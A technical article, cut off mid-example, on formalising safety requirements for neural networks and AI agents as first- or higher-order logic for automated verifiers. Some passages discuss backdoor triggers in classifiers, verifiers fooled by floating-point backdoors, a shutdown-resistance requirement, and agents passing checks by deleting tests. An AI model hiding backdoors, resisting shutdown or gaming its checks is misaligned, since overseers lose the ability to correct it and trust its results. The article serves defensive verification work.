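# First-Order and Higher-Order Specifications for Verifying Learned Agents

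## Background: logical order, runs and automated verifiers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, mostly done by computer, to establish that a system meets a requirement. The requirement has to be a logical formula, and logicians classify formulas by what the words "every" and "some" range over. In a first-order formula, they range over single objects, such as numbers. In a second-order formula, they may also range over properties, sets or functions of those objects. The difference matters for learned agents, systems whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer's instructions, because automatic verifiers mostly accept first-order formulas and many safety requirements for such agents do not start out in that form.

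Consider a neural network that controls a motor. Its engineers want a guarantee that "the controller's output never exceeds 1". With f for the function that the network computes and D for the set of inputs it can receive, the output bound becomes

∀x (D(x) → f(x) ≤ 1),

where ∀ means "for all" and → means "implies". Later the engineers retrain the network, which now computes a different function g, and they would like to keep the benefit of their earlier tests: "the retrained controller has every property the tested one had". In symbols,

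∀P (P(f) → P(g)).

A solver can take the output bound as it stands, because x stands for a list of numbers, f is a fixed piece of arithmetic, and refuting the formula means finding numbers that satisfy a few inequalities. To refute the retraining requirement, a solver would have to find a property that f has and g lacks, which amounts to a set of controllers that contains f but not g. The property need not be one the engineers care about. Solver input languages usually have no variable that ranges over all such sets. *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) describes the common input language for one large family of solvers, and its quantifiers are first-order. Version 2.7 added functions that a formula can handle as values, but it treats them as one more kind of object, and full higher-order logic is planned for Version 3. VNN-LIB, the usual query language for neural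 networks, is narrower. In *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a query contains no quantifiers, only constraints on a network's inputs, outputs and hidden layers, and the solver looks for values that satisfy them.

### Logical order

An individual is an object that first-order variables range over in a given formalisation. In f(x) ≤ 1, x stands for an individual. A first-order formula quantifies only over individuals. For example, ∀x ∃y (y > x), where ∃ means "there exists", means that every number has a larger one.

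A second-order formula also quantifies over properties, sets, relations or functions of individuals. A standard sample, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019), is the induction axiom for the natural numbers:

∀X ([X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y+1))] → ∀y X(y)).

Here ∧ means "and", and X ranges over properties of natural numbers. By this axiom, any property that holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, holds of every natural number. No first-order formula fully expresses the axiom.

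Higher-order logic also quantifies over properties of properties, functions of functions, and so on. The order of the retraining requirement, ∀P (P(f) → P(g)), depends on what we choose as individuals. If the individuals are controllers, then f and g name individuals, P is a property of individuals, and the formula is second-order. If the individuals are numbers, then f and g are functions, P is a property of functions, and the same formula is third-order. The same English requirement can therefore have formalisations of different orders, and choosing the individuals well can lower the order.

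Tool builders also have a theoretical reason to stay with first-order logic. Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 guarantees a proof for every first-order formula that is true under all interpretations, so a systematic search will eventually find one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no such theorem can hold for second-order logic when its variables range over all sets of individuals.

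### Runs and requirements on runs

A motor controller acts repeatedly, and many requirements concern its whole behaviour over time. A run is one complete execution of a system, recorded as a sequence of states or events. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call runs "traces" in *Hyperproperties* and model a system as the set of all its runs. They treat every run as infinite, extending any run that ends by repeating its last state forever. A property of runs is a set of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies the property when all the system's runs belong to that set.

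A safety property is a property of single runs whose every violation shows in some finite initial part of the run. More exactly, a set S of runs is a safety property if

∀t (t ∉ S → ∃m (m ≤ t ∧ ∀t′ (m ≤ t′ → t′ ∉ S))),

where t and t′ are runs, m is a finite sequence of states, and m ≤ t means that t begins with m. Whenever a run t is unacceptable, in other words, it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the rule that a system may not write to the network after it has read from a file. Once a read and a later write have both happened, the violation is on record and nothing afterwards undoes it. The rule that every request eventually gets a response is different. However long a request has waited, the response may still come, so no finite beginning settles the matter and the rule is not a safety property.

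A hyperproperty is a property of the whole set of a system's runs, formally a set of sets of runs. Hyperproperties can express requirements that do not apply to each run separately. For example, requiring the mean response time over all runs to be below one second allows a slow run if enough others are fast, whereas requiring the mean within each run to be below one second constrains every run separately.

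Removing runs from a system can never break a property of single runs, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no fixed rule for which. It meets the requirement that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, because both 0 and 1 are possible either way. If we remove runs until the system always outputs the secret bit, the requirement fails, even though every remaining run was a run of the original system. Retraining could therefore make a policy violate a hyperproperty it used to satisfy, even if the policy only became more predictable and did nothing new.

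Whether "for all runs" is a first-order quantifier depends on what the individuals are. If they are moments in time, a run is a function from moments to states, and the quantifier is second-order. If they are runs, it is first-order. Clarkson and Schneider report that second-order logic is enough to express all their examples of hyperproperties, and they believe, but have not proved, that it is enough for all others.

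### How an automated verifier works

Most automated verifiers check a requirement by negating it and searching for a counterexample. According to Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a requirement on a network f usually has the form "for all x, if the input condition P(x) holds, then the output condition Q(f(x)) holds". The verifier looks for an x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) does not satisfy Q. If no such x exists, the requirement holds.

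A small network from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, can stand in for the motor controller. It has two inputs and computes

y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0),

which always equals the larger of x₁ and x₂. The function max(z, 0) is the ReLU, a very common building block of neural networks, and in logic it is a choice between two linear cases: either z ≤ 0 and the result is 0, or z > 0 and the result is z. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The negated output bound asks for numbers x₁ and x₂ in that range with y > 1. None exist, so the bound holds. Let x₁ go up to 2 instead, and the solver can return x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0, where the output is 1.5.

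Solvers report one of three outcomes. "Satisfiable" means that the solver found values that meet all the constraints. Because the requirement was negated, these values violate it. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such values exist, so the requirement holds. "Unknown" means that the search was inconclusive, for instance because time ran out or the solver's methods do not cover the formula, and it is no evidence either way about the controller. Time limits are normal. *VNN-COMP 2025 Report* (Kaulen, 2025) defines a problem instance in the annual competition of neural network verifiers as an input and output condition, a network and a timeout.

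Mistakes in the negation are common. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that VNN-LIB left users to write it by hand. An engineer who forgets it and submits "the input is in D and the output is at most 1" will get "satisfiable" if even one input in D produces an output of at most 1.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs, and trusting it means trusting the solver, a large program optimised for speed. Some verifiers, including the neural network verifier Marabou, therefore produce a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check. However, Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results.

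Four kinds of tool recur in this field:

- An SMT solver (the letters abbreviate "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether a first-order formula can be satisfied, given a background theory such as the arithmetic of real numbers.
- A neural network verifier is a solver specialised in asking whether some input makes a network meet given constraints.
- A model checker takes a model of a system, often a finite graph of states, and decides whether it satisfies a formula about its runs. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes a basic algorithm for formulas that compare runs, and it too begins with the negation.
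- A proof assistant checks, step by step, a proof that a person or another program has written, and its language allows quantifiers over properties and functions. Roy and colleagues used one, Agda, to check the internal consistency of their standard.

### Sound and complete reductions

If no automatic tool accepts a requirement, a user can translate it into one that a tool does accept. The translation is a sound reduction if every system that passes the check meets the original requirement, and a complete reduction if every system that meets the original requirement passes the check. If a reduction is sound but not complete, a system that fails the check may still meet the original requirement. If it is complete but not sound, a system that passes may still violate the requirement.

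| | The reduction is sound | The reduction is complete |
|---|---|---|
| **The check passes** | The original requirement holds. | No conclusion: the requirement may still fail. |
| **The check fails** | No conclusion: the counterexample may be an artefact of the translation. | The original requirement fails. |

"Fails" here means that the tool found a counterexample to the translated requirement. An "unknown" belongs in neither row.

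Cordeiro and colleagues discuss an encoding that is sound but not complete. Suppose a network receives a "No" or "Yes" input as 0 or 1. Requiring exactly these two values makes the verifier choose between cases, and the computation needed rises steeply with the number of such choices. The common shortcut is to allow every number from 0 to 1. A property proved over this range still holds for the two real cases, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds to no input the system could receive.

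Many verifiers can be unsound in practice because they treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes in floating point. Researchers have found floating-point counterexamples to guarantees that such verifiers had issued, and others have built networks with hidden backdoors that cannot be detected if rounding is ignored. The verifiers can also be incomplete, since a counterexample in exact arithmetic may not occur in the deployed network.

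Some reductions are both sound and complete. Bollig shows how to translate any ReLU network into a first-order formula of linear real arithmetic (addition, comparison, and multiplication by fixed numbers) that is true of exactly the input-output pairs the network computes. The translation is fast, and an algorithm can decide every formula of that arithmetic. Any property expressible in this arithmetic can therefore be decided for the network as a function on real numbers, but the result may not hold for an implementation that uses floating-point numbers.

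### What a formula can refer to in a learned agent

In logical terms, a neural network that classifies or scores its input is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. In ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, a network receives five measurements of the position and movement of two aircraft and recommends one of five actions, such as a weak left turn or "clear of conflict". Cordeiro and colleagues recount that the engineers specified properties the network should have, including that it never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Every quantifier in that requirement ranges over measurements.

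A policy, the part of a reinforcement-learning agent that picks an action in each state, works in a loop with its environment, which changes after each action. The formula then needs a model of the environment, often a set of differential equations, as well as of the network, and it can refer to states, times and runs. Bollig gives the example of a system variable that must fall back below a critical threshold soon after reaching it. In a loop, the output bound "never exceeds 1" may cover only the inputs that arise in actual runs, so a controller could break the bound for some input in D but never in operation.

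A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a model, reads the reply and carries out the tool calls in it, such as opening a file or sending a message. The model is still a function on numbers, but hardly anyone can state a requirement such as "does not leak the customer's address" in terms of those numbers. A formula can instead refer to the log of events, and the rule against writing to the network after reading a file applies to that log unchanged. The simplest treatment assumes the model may return any text, so any guarantee must come from the program around it.

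### Complexity classes

Computer scientists group yes-or-no problems into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, such as the number of neurons in a network.

- **P**: a program can solve every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.
- **NP**: every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in such time. "Does some input violate the bound?" is an example for ReLU networks, with the violation as certificate.
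- **coNP**: every "no" has such a certificate. "Does the bound hold for all inputs?" is the matching example.
- **Polynomial hierarchy**: the problems that a fixed number of switches between "for all" and "there exists", over short objects, can express. NP and coNP form its first level.
- **PSPACE**: a program can solve every case with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. All the classes above lie inside it.
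- **Undecidable**: no program answers every case correctly. Satisfiability in the theory of arrays is an example once formulas may use quantifiers freely, as Barrett and colleagues mention.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Finding a violation in a neural network is NP-complete even for simple networks, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. This means that no algorithm runs in polynomial time on all networks unless P equals NP, which is an open question. Similarly, PSPACE-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and PSPACE are different. Undecidability depends on no such assumption. All of these results concern the worst case, and a solver may verify a particular large network in seconds and time out on a smaller one.

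## Finding what a safety requirement quantifies over

Safety requirements usually reach engineers as English sentences, and English often leaves the quantifiers out. "The assistant's reply does not depend on the customer's address" contains neither "every" nor "some", yet any formula for it needs at least two quantifiers. Five steps bring them out:

1. Name the individuals. They may be numbers, states, time steps or runs.
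2. Write the requirement as a formula and replace each abbreviation with its definition.
3. List the quantifiers in order, outermost first, with the range of each.
4. Mark every quantifier that ranges over sets, functions, strategies or programs.
5. Mark every alternation.

Suppose that a network f computes the reply from a list of numbers x, and that x_P is the public part of x, the numbers that do not encode the address. We take lists of numbers as the individuals. If the reply does not depend on the address, some rule h must produce it from the public part alone:

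∃h ∀x (f(x) = h(x_P)).

The quantifiers are ∃h and ∀x. Since h is a function, the formula is second-order, and it has one alternation. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes the requirement without h:

∀x ∀x′ (x_P = x′_P → f(x) = f(x′)).

Any two inputs with the same public part must get the same reply. Both quantifiers now range over individual inputs, and they do not alternate. The two formulas are equivalent. If there is a rule h that computes the reply from the public part, inputs with the same public part get the same reply. Conversely, if they always do, we can define h by looking up the reply to any input with the given public part. So when a first formula quantifies over functions, it is worth looking for an equivalent one that does not.

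### Words that hide a quantifier

Several other everyday phrases work like "depends on":

- "Can reach": state b is reachable from state s if ∀X ((X(s) ∧ ∀u ∀v (X(u) ∧ Step(u, v) → X(v))) → X(b)). Every set of states that contains s, and that no step leaves, also contains b.
- "Knows": on run t, agent i knows that a condition φ holds if ∀t′ (t ~ᵢ t′ → φ(t′)), where t ~ᵢ t′ means that agent i cannot tell the two runs apart. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Hyperproperties*, use this definition.
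- "Has some goal that explains": a policy π has such a goal if ∃u ∀s ∀a (u(s, π(s)) ≥ u(s, a)), where u scores each action a in each state s. The policy always picks an action with the top score.
- "No strategy would": no strategy would keep the agent running after the operator presses the off button if ¬∃σ ∃s ¬Off(σ, s). Here ¬ means "not", σ is a function from states to actions, and Off(σ, s) means that the system is off ten steps after a press in state s.
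- "Any property that held in testing": such a property also holds in deployment if ∀P (∀x (T(x) → P(f(x))) → ∀y (D(y) → P(f(y)))), where T is the set of test inputs and D the set of deployment inputs.

We list the quantifiers of such a formula by moving them all to the front. A quantifier switches between "for all" and "there exists" when it moves out past a negation, so the shutdown requirement becomes ∀σ ∀s Off(σ, s), with no alternation. A quantifier also switches when it moves out of the premise of an implication. In the testing requirement, the "for all x" over test inputs therefore becomes "there exists", and the list is ∀P, ∀y, ∃x. We could also put ∃x before ∀y, but that would give two alternations instead of one. When more than one order is possible, we count the alternations in the order that has the fewest.

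### Order and range

Swapping two quantifiers of different kinds usually changes the requirement. A classifier with a backdoor behaves normally until its input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values, and then always outputs the attacker's chosen class j. If c(x) is the class of x, and x[τ] is x with the patch τ written over it, Wurm's formula for such a trigger is ∃τ ∀x (c(x[τ]) = j), which means that one patch works on every input. The much weaker formula ∀x ∃τ (c(x[τ]) = j) only requires that each input has some patch that works on it.

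The range of each quantifier matters too. Pixels in a stored image take finitely many values, but many backdoor detectors search over all real numbers. Wurm constructs a one-input network that outputs 1 for inputs 0 and 1, outputs 0 for input ½, and assigns class j whenever its output is below ½. The network has no trigger if triggers must be 0 or 1, but if they can be any real number, ½ is a trigger and the clean network looks backdoored. Wurm suggests this may explain why some detectors reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

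Replacing a constant in a requirement with a universally quantified variable can make the requirement too strong. Local robustness requires every input within distance ε of a fixed, known input x₀ to get the same class as x₀. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that if we require this around every input, the network must give all inputs the same class. This is because we can get from any input to any other in steps shorter than ε, and the class may not change at any step. They therefore allow small changes in the class scores, or an extra "not robust" class for inputs near a boundary.

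For neural networks, we should also note whether a variable stands for an input or a weight. The requirement "No small fault in the stored weights pushes the output over 1" quantifies over weights, which are numbers, so the formula is still first-order. But a weight multiplies other unknown values inside the network, so the constraints are no longer linear.

Randomness can add an alternation. A language-model agent samples its replies, so two runs with the same public input may differ even if the secret plays no part. A formula that compares two runs directly would reject this agent. Generalized noninterference, an older security policy, allows for randomness by bringing in a third run:

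∀t ∀t′ ∃t″ (secret(t″) = secret(t) ∧ public(t″) = public(t′)).

Whatever an observer sees in t′ must also be possible with the secret inputs of t. Here public(t) covers the inputs and outputs that the observer sees.

We can make non-dependence tolerant without adding a quantifier alternation by putting the tolerance on each pair of inputs: ∀x ∀x′ (x_P = x′_P → ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ), where ‖·‖ measures distance. Wurm argues that exact non-dependence is too strict for trained networks, and that the tolerant version needs one more alternation. The second claim is true of the version Wurm chooses, which compares the outputs of two whole populations and requires each output from one to lie close to some output from the other.

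### Why order is relative

Is "knows" a higher-order word? Its quantifier ranges over runs, so the answer depends on whether runs are individuals. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013), in *A temporal logic of security*, proposed HyperLTL, a logic whose variables stand for whole runs. Finkbeiner uses it to express observational determinism, the requirement that runs with the same public input look the same to an outside observer. In slightly simplified notation:

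∀t ∀t′ (in(t) = in(t′) → G (out(t) = out(t′))).

G means "at every time step", in(t) is the public input at the start of run t, and out(t) is that run's output at the current step. If we treat runs as individuals, "for all pairs of runs" is first-order quantification.

Now let time steps be the only individuals, and suppose that inputs and outputs are single bits. A run is then a pair of sets: the set I of steps at which the input is 1, and the set O of steps at which the output is 1. If Run(I, O) means that the system has such a run, the same requirement becomes

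∀I ∀O ∀I′ ∀O′ (Run(I, O) ∧ Run(I′, O′) ∧ (I(0) ↔ I′(0)) → ∀i (O(i) ↔ O′(i))),

where ↔ means "exactly when". The four outer quantifiers range over sets of time steps, so this formula is second-order.

A third option is to quantify over positions on runs, such as "step 5 of run t", as in *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties* (2016). A special relation links positions at the same time step on different runs. This logic is also first-order, but Finkbeiner reports that it can express strictly more than HyperLTL, so two first-order formalisations may differ in what they can express.

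Logicians call HyperLTL first-order, even though a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, because HyperLTL's variables range over single runs, which are the individuals of the logic. Each system is a set of runs, so the collection of all systems that satisfy a formula is a set of sets. Similarly, the formula ∀x (T(x) → x > 0) has one variable, which ranges over numbers, but the collection of all sets T that satisfy it is a set of sets.

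HyperLTL is not enough when the formula has to pick a set of runs. Beutner and colleagues give the example of common knowledge, where all agents know φ, all know that all know it, and so on without end. Their formula starts from a run and requires a set of runs that contains it, contains every run that some agent cannot distinguish from a member, and contains only runs where φ holds. To express this, they add variables for sets of runs. Frenkel, Regaud and Zimmermann (2023), in *The Complexity of Second-order HyperLTL*, compare the resulting logic with third-order arithmetic, because a set of runs is a set of sets of time steps.

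### Ten requirements for learned agents

In the table, x ≤ᵢ x′ means that x′ equals x except that its i-th entry may be larger. Deploy and Test are true of deployment and test runs, t ≈ t′ means that the agent takes the same actions in both runs, and t′ ~ t″ means that at least one agent cannot tell the two runs apart. Start, Step and Bad describe the system's starting states, steps and bad states. The last column counts only the quantifiers written out, not those over time steps inside abbreviations such as ≈. The shutdown and goal rows each give one simple formalisation of several possible.

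| Requirement | Individuals | Formula | Order | Alternations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded output | Inputs | ∀x (D(x) → f(x) ≤ 1) | First | 0 |
| Local robustness | Inputs | ∀x (‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε → c(x) = c(x₀)) | First | 0 |
| Monotonicity | Inputs | ∀x ∀x′ (x ≤ᵢ x′ → f(x) ≤ f(x′)) | First | 0 |
| Non-dependence on a secret | Inputs | ∀x ∀x′ (x_P = x′_P → f(x) = f(x′)) | First | 0 |
| Same behaviour in test and deployment | Runs | ∀t ∃t′ (Deploy(t) → (Test(t′) ∧ t ≈ t′)) | First | 1 |
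| Never reaching a bad state | States | ∃X ∀s ∀s′ ((Start(s) → X(s)) ∧ (X(s) ∧ Step(s, s′) → X(s′)) ∧ (X(s) → ¬Bad(s))) | Second | 1 |
| Common knowledge of φ on every run | Runs | ∀t ∃X ∀t′ ∀t″ (X(t) ∧ (X(t′) ∧ t′ ~ t″ → X(t″)) ∧ (X(t′) → φ(t′))) | Second | 2 |
| Absence of a hidden trigger for class j | Inputs and patches | ∀τ ∃x (c(x[τ]) ≠ j) | First | 1 |
| No strategy that defeats shutdown | States and actions | ∀σ ∀s Off(σ, s) | Second | 0 |
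| Existence of a goal | States, actions and scores | ∃u ∀s ∀a (u(s, π(s)) ≥ u(s, a)) | Second | 1 |

### When a quantifier is missing

A formula that lacks a quantifier often accepts clearly wrong behaviour. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a program must return the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted list. A faulty specification requires only that the list has k at the returned position p. "Leftmost" also requires ∀q (q < p → list[q] ≠ k). For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the correct answer is 1, counting from 0, but the faulty specification also accepts 3, so a verifier could certify a program that returns 3.

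The same mistake is easy to make with the customer's address. An engineer might write "in every run, the address does not appear in any message", which quantifies over one run at a time. An agent that offers same-day delivery only to customers in certain postcodes would satisfy this requirement, even though its messages reveal something about the address. Detecting this leak requires comparing two runs with different addresses.

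The remedy is to test the formula on cases with known answers, including cases it should reject. Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications that language models wrote for 581 programming problems. They turned each specification into runnable code and ran it on valid and invalid inputs and on correct and incorrect outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, passed on 77.8% of the problems, and the other frontier models passed on 51.1% to 57.8%. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. An engineer who has a model write the formula should therefore test it on a deliberately leaky agent before trusting an "unsatisfiable" result from the solver.

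### When a formula is true for an empty reason

The formula ∀x (D(x) → f(x) ≤ 1) is vacuously true of every network if no input satisfies D. If an engineer swaps two bounds in D and writes "10 ≤ speed ≤ 1", the solver will return "unsatisfiable", just as it does for a real proof. *LASA* (2025) gives the standard hardware example, in which "every request is eventually followed by a grant" holds in a system that never sends a request. IBM's verification group in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem.

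The simplest test for vacuity is to use the solver to check whether any input satisfies the premise. *LASA* defines a system as satisfying a formula vacuously if some part of the formula has no effect on whether the system satisfies it. This gives a more general test. We can replace f(x) ≤ 1 with an absurd bound, such as f(x) ≤ −1000, and run the check again. If it still passes, the bound had no effect on the result. For controllers, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) mentions a related check of whether the environment alone makes the formula true. If it does, any other policy would pass too.

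Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, apply the replacement test to mathematical statements in the proof assistant Lean. They replace a statement's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and check whether the proof still works. They added the test after a language model judged one formalised statement faithful even though its assumptions contradicted each other, which made any conclusion provable. Combined with numerical checks and review by language models, the test forms a strict filter. Of 471 statements about special functions, 105 passed the filter, and 5 of those were wrong. When GPT-5.5 judged alone, 178 passed and 28 of those were wrong. But the filter also flagged 45% of the correct statements.

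Checks on the work of AI agents have the same weakness. If the check is "every test in the file passes", an agent can satisfy it by deleting the tests. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of agent programs, all in code that had shipped and passed review. One, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from its list of genuine references, so it never examined an invented case from an unknown series of law reports.

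A condition that holds vacuously can also cause a false alarm. Wurm considers the condition that any two inputs whose outputs fall in a region B lie close together, so an output in B nearly identifies its input. If no input produces an output in B, the condition still holds, and an auditor might report a privacy leak that can never happen.

Formulas that begin with "there exists" can be empty in a different way, because a useless object may satisfy them. The goal formula in the table is true of every policy, even one that ignores its situation, because u can give every action the same score, which makes whatever the policy does a best choice. Ruling out constant scores does not help, since u can also give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. The formula can distinguish between policies only if we restrict u in advance to a narrower list of goals.

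## Removing quantifiers over properties without loss

Some quantifiers over properties can be removed without changing the requirement, because there is a first-order formula that is true of exactly the same systems. Restricting a quantifier to a narrower list, by contrast, changes the requirement. Replacing the original with the equivalent first-order formula is both sound and complete. Whether such a formula exists depends on whether the quantifier is "for all" or "there exists", and on how the property occurs in the rest of the formula.

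### A leading "for all" and uninterpreted symbols

Take the requirement that any property which held in testing also holds in deployment:

∀P (∀x (T(x) → P(f(x))) → ∀y (D(y) → P(f(y)))).

To prove the claim, we negate it and look for a counterexample, which is a property P and a deployment input y such that P holds of every test output but not of f(y). An SMT solver can give a symbol without a fixed meaning any interpretation that fits the constraints, so we can declare P as such a symbol and delete its quantifier. Microsoft's *Uninterpreted Functions and Constants*, part of the guide to the SMT solver Z3, calls these symbols uninterpreted. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the claim holds for every P, although the solver never handled a quantifier over properties.

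Suppose that f is the small network that returns the larger of its two inputs, and that the tests covered only (0, 0) and (1, 0), with outputs 0 and 1. For the deployment input (0.5, 0) the output is 0.5. The solver can answer "satisfiable" and return a P that is true of 0 and 1 and false of 0.5. All it knows about an uninterpreted P is that equal arguments get equal answers, so it can find a counterexample whenever some deployment output differs from every test output. The requirement is therefore equivalent to

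∀y (D(y) → ∃x (T(x) ∧ f(x) = f(y))).

A controller with a continuous output will almost never satisfy this. An ACAS Xu network satisfies it once the tests have produced all five of its possible actions, even if it recommends them in the wrong situations. This is because P is a property of outputs alone, and whether an action suits the situation also depends on the input.

The retraining requirement ∀P (P(f) → P(g)) also reduces to a first-order formula, ∀x (f(x) = g(x)). Wernhard (2025), in *Interpolation with Automated First-Order Reasoning*, lists the general equivalence under the name of Leibniz: ∀P (P(a) → P(b)) holds exactly when a = b. The tested controller f has the property "computes the same function as f", so the retrained controller g must have it too. A solver can therefore look for an input on which the two networks differ. Engineers who retrain a network presumably want some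 outputs to change, so they cannot have meant "every property" literally.

A leading "there exists P" does not work this way. Consider a counter that starts at 2 and doubles at every step. To show that it never reaches 3, we can look for a set X that contains 2, contains the double of each of its members, and leaves out 3:

∃X (X(2) ∧ ∀u (X(u) → X(u + u)) ∧ ¬X(3)).

*An abstract fixed-point theorem for Horn formula equations* (Hetzl and Kloibhofer, 2025) uses this formula as an example. The formula is true because the even numbers are such a set. But if we declare X as an uninterpreted symbol, negate the rest and run the solver, it can return "satisfiable" with X as the empty set, which doesn't contain 2. This shows only that the empty set fails, which doesn't refute the claim that some set succeeds. The negation of "there exists X" begins with "for all X", but a declared symbol stands for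 a single interpretation that the solver picks.

We could instead assert the formula without negating it, so that "satisfiable" is the result we want. The solver then has to describe an infinite set of numbers, which in practice means finding a formula that defines it. *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* (2023) describes solvers that search for such formulas, and notes that a suitable set may exist even if no first-order formula defines it. The method also requires everything else in the formula to be fixed. If the system has an unknown parameter, such as the load on a motor, the solver may pick a convenient load along with X, whereas the requirement is that a suitable X exists for every load.

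### Inheriting every property of runs

For an agent that acts in a loop, "the new agent has every property the old one had" is usually about runs. Let Old(t) mean that t is a run of the old agent, and New(t) that t is a run of the new one. The requirement is

∀P (∀t (Old(t) → P(t)) → ∀t (New(t) → P(t))),

and it is equivalent to ∀t (New(t) → Old(t)), which means that every run of the new agent is a run of the old one. One direction is immediate: if all new runs are old runs, whatever holds of all old runs holds of all new ones. For the other direction, let P be Old itself. Every old run has this property, so by the requirement every new run has it too.

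Compiler researchers use the same equivalence. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) relates it to a standard criterion of compiler correctness, which requires every run of the compiled program to be a run of the source program. A compiler meets this criterion exactly when it preserves every property of single runs.

Inclusion can be very hard or very easy to satisfy. If two deterministic controllers start from the same states in the same deterministic environment, each has exactly one run per starting state, so inclusion forces the new controller to behave exactly like the old one. If a language model may return any text, the agent's set of runs depends only on the program around the model, so an agent with a new model in the same program inherits every property of the old agent. But neither agent satisfies "never sends a rude message", because some possible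 run contains a rude message, however improbable.

The condition changes with the range of P. In the table, "subset-closed" describes a hyperproperty that removing runs can never break.

| P ranges over | The new agent inherits every such P exactly when | The choice of P that forces this |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of single runs | every new run is an old run | being an old run |
| Safety properties | every finite beginning of a new run also begins some old run | having only finite beginnings that also begin old runs |
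| Hyperproperties | both agents have the same set of runs | having exactly the old set of runs |
| Subset-closed hyperproperties | every new run is an old run | having no run outside the old set |
| A finite list | the new agent passes each listed property that the old one has | none |

To justify the safety row, suppose that every finite beginning of a new run also begins some old run. If a new run violates a safety property, it has a finite beginning such that every continuation of it violates the property. Some old run also begins this way, so the old agent violates the property too. The new agent therefore inherits every safety property that the old agent satisfies.

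Inclusion of finite beginnings is weaker than inclusion of runs. Suppose the old agent can work for any number of steps but always eventually stops, and the new agent can also work forever. Every finite beginning of the endless run also begins some old run, so the new agent inherits every safety property. It does not satisfy "the agent eventually stops", which is not a safety property. Abate and colleagues use a similar construction, with a limit on the number of events, to show that the two conditions differ for compilers. The two inclusions are equivalent for a finite graph of states in which every infinite path counts as a run. The old agent cannot be such a graph, since a finite graph that allows arbitrarily long stretches of work also allows an endless one.

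Preserving every hyperproperty requires the new agent to have exactly the same runs as the old one, because a hyperproperty can require that certain runs exist. Abate and colleagues conclude that a compiler that preserves all hyperproperties could not even replace a nondeterministic scheduler with a deterministic one. Observational determinism, which requires runs with the same public input to look the same, is subset-closed, so it still holds if the new agent's runs are all runs of the old one. Generalized noninterference may not hold, because it requires that for any two runs a certain third run exists, and the new agent may lack that run.

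With a finite list P₁, …, Pₖ, "for all P" abbreviates k separate implications. Let Q be the set of runs that satisfy every listed property that holds of the old agent. The requirement is then that every run of the new agent lies in Q. Q contains the old runs and usually many others, so the new agent may do things the old one never did, as long as they violate none of those properties. This is closer to what engineers mean by "keep the benefit of our tests", but it does not protect properties they forgot to list.

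A program can decide inclusion when both agents are finite graphs of states. It follows the new agent event by event and tracks which states the old agent could be in after the same events. Inclusion fails if the new agent can produce an event that the old one cannot produce from any of those states. If the events so far always determine the old agent's state, the program visits at most 1,000 pairs of states for 50 new and 20 old states. Otherwise it must track sets of old states. Twenty states have 1,048,576 subsets, so there may be 52,428,800 combinations with the 50 new states. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so making the old agent's log detailed enough to determine its state can save a lot of computation.

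### Ackermann's lemma

Some formulas of the form "there exists P" do have exact first-order equivalents. The basic tool goes back to a 1935 paper by the logician Wilhelm Ackermann. An occurrence of P is negative if it lies under an odd number of negations, where the premise of an implication counts as one negation. Otherwise it is positive. Let G be a formula that does not contain P, and let F be a formula in which P occurs only negatively. Then

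∃P (∀x (G(x) → P(x)) ∧ F(P)) is equivalent to F(G),

where F(G) is F with G in place of P. The condition on x makes G the smallest candidate for P. If F holds for some larger P, it also holds for G, because shrinking P cannot falsify a formula in which P occurs only negatively. Conversely, if F(G) holds, then G is itself a suitable P. Wernhard also gives the mirror image, in which G is the largest candidate and P occurs only positively in F.

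Suppose we require a set Safe that contains all starting states and no bad ones:

∃Safe (∀s (Start(s) → Safe(s)) ∧ ∀s (Safe(s) → ¬Bad(s))).

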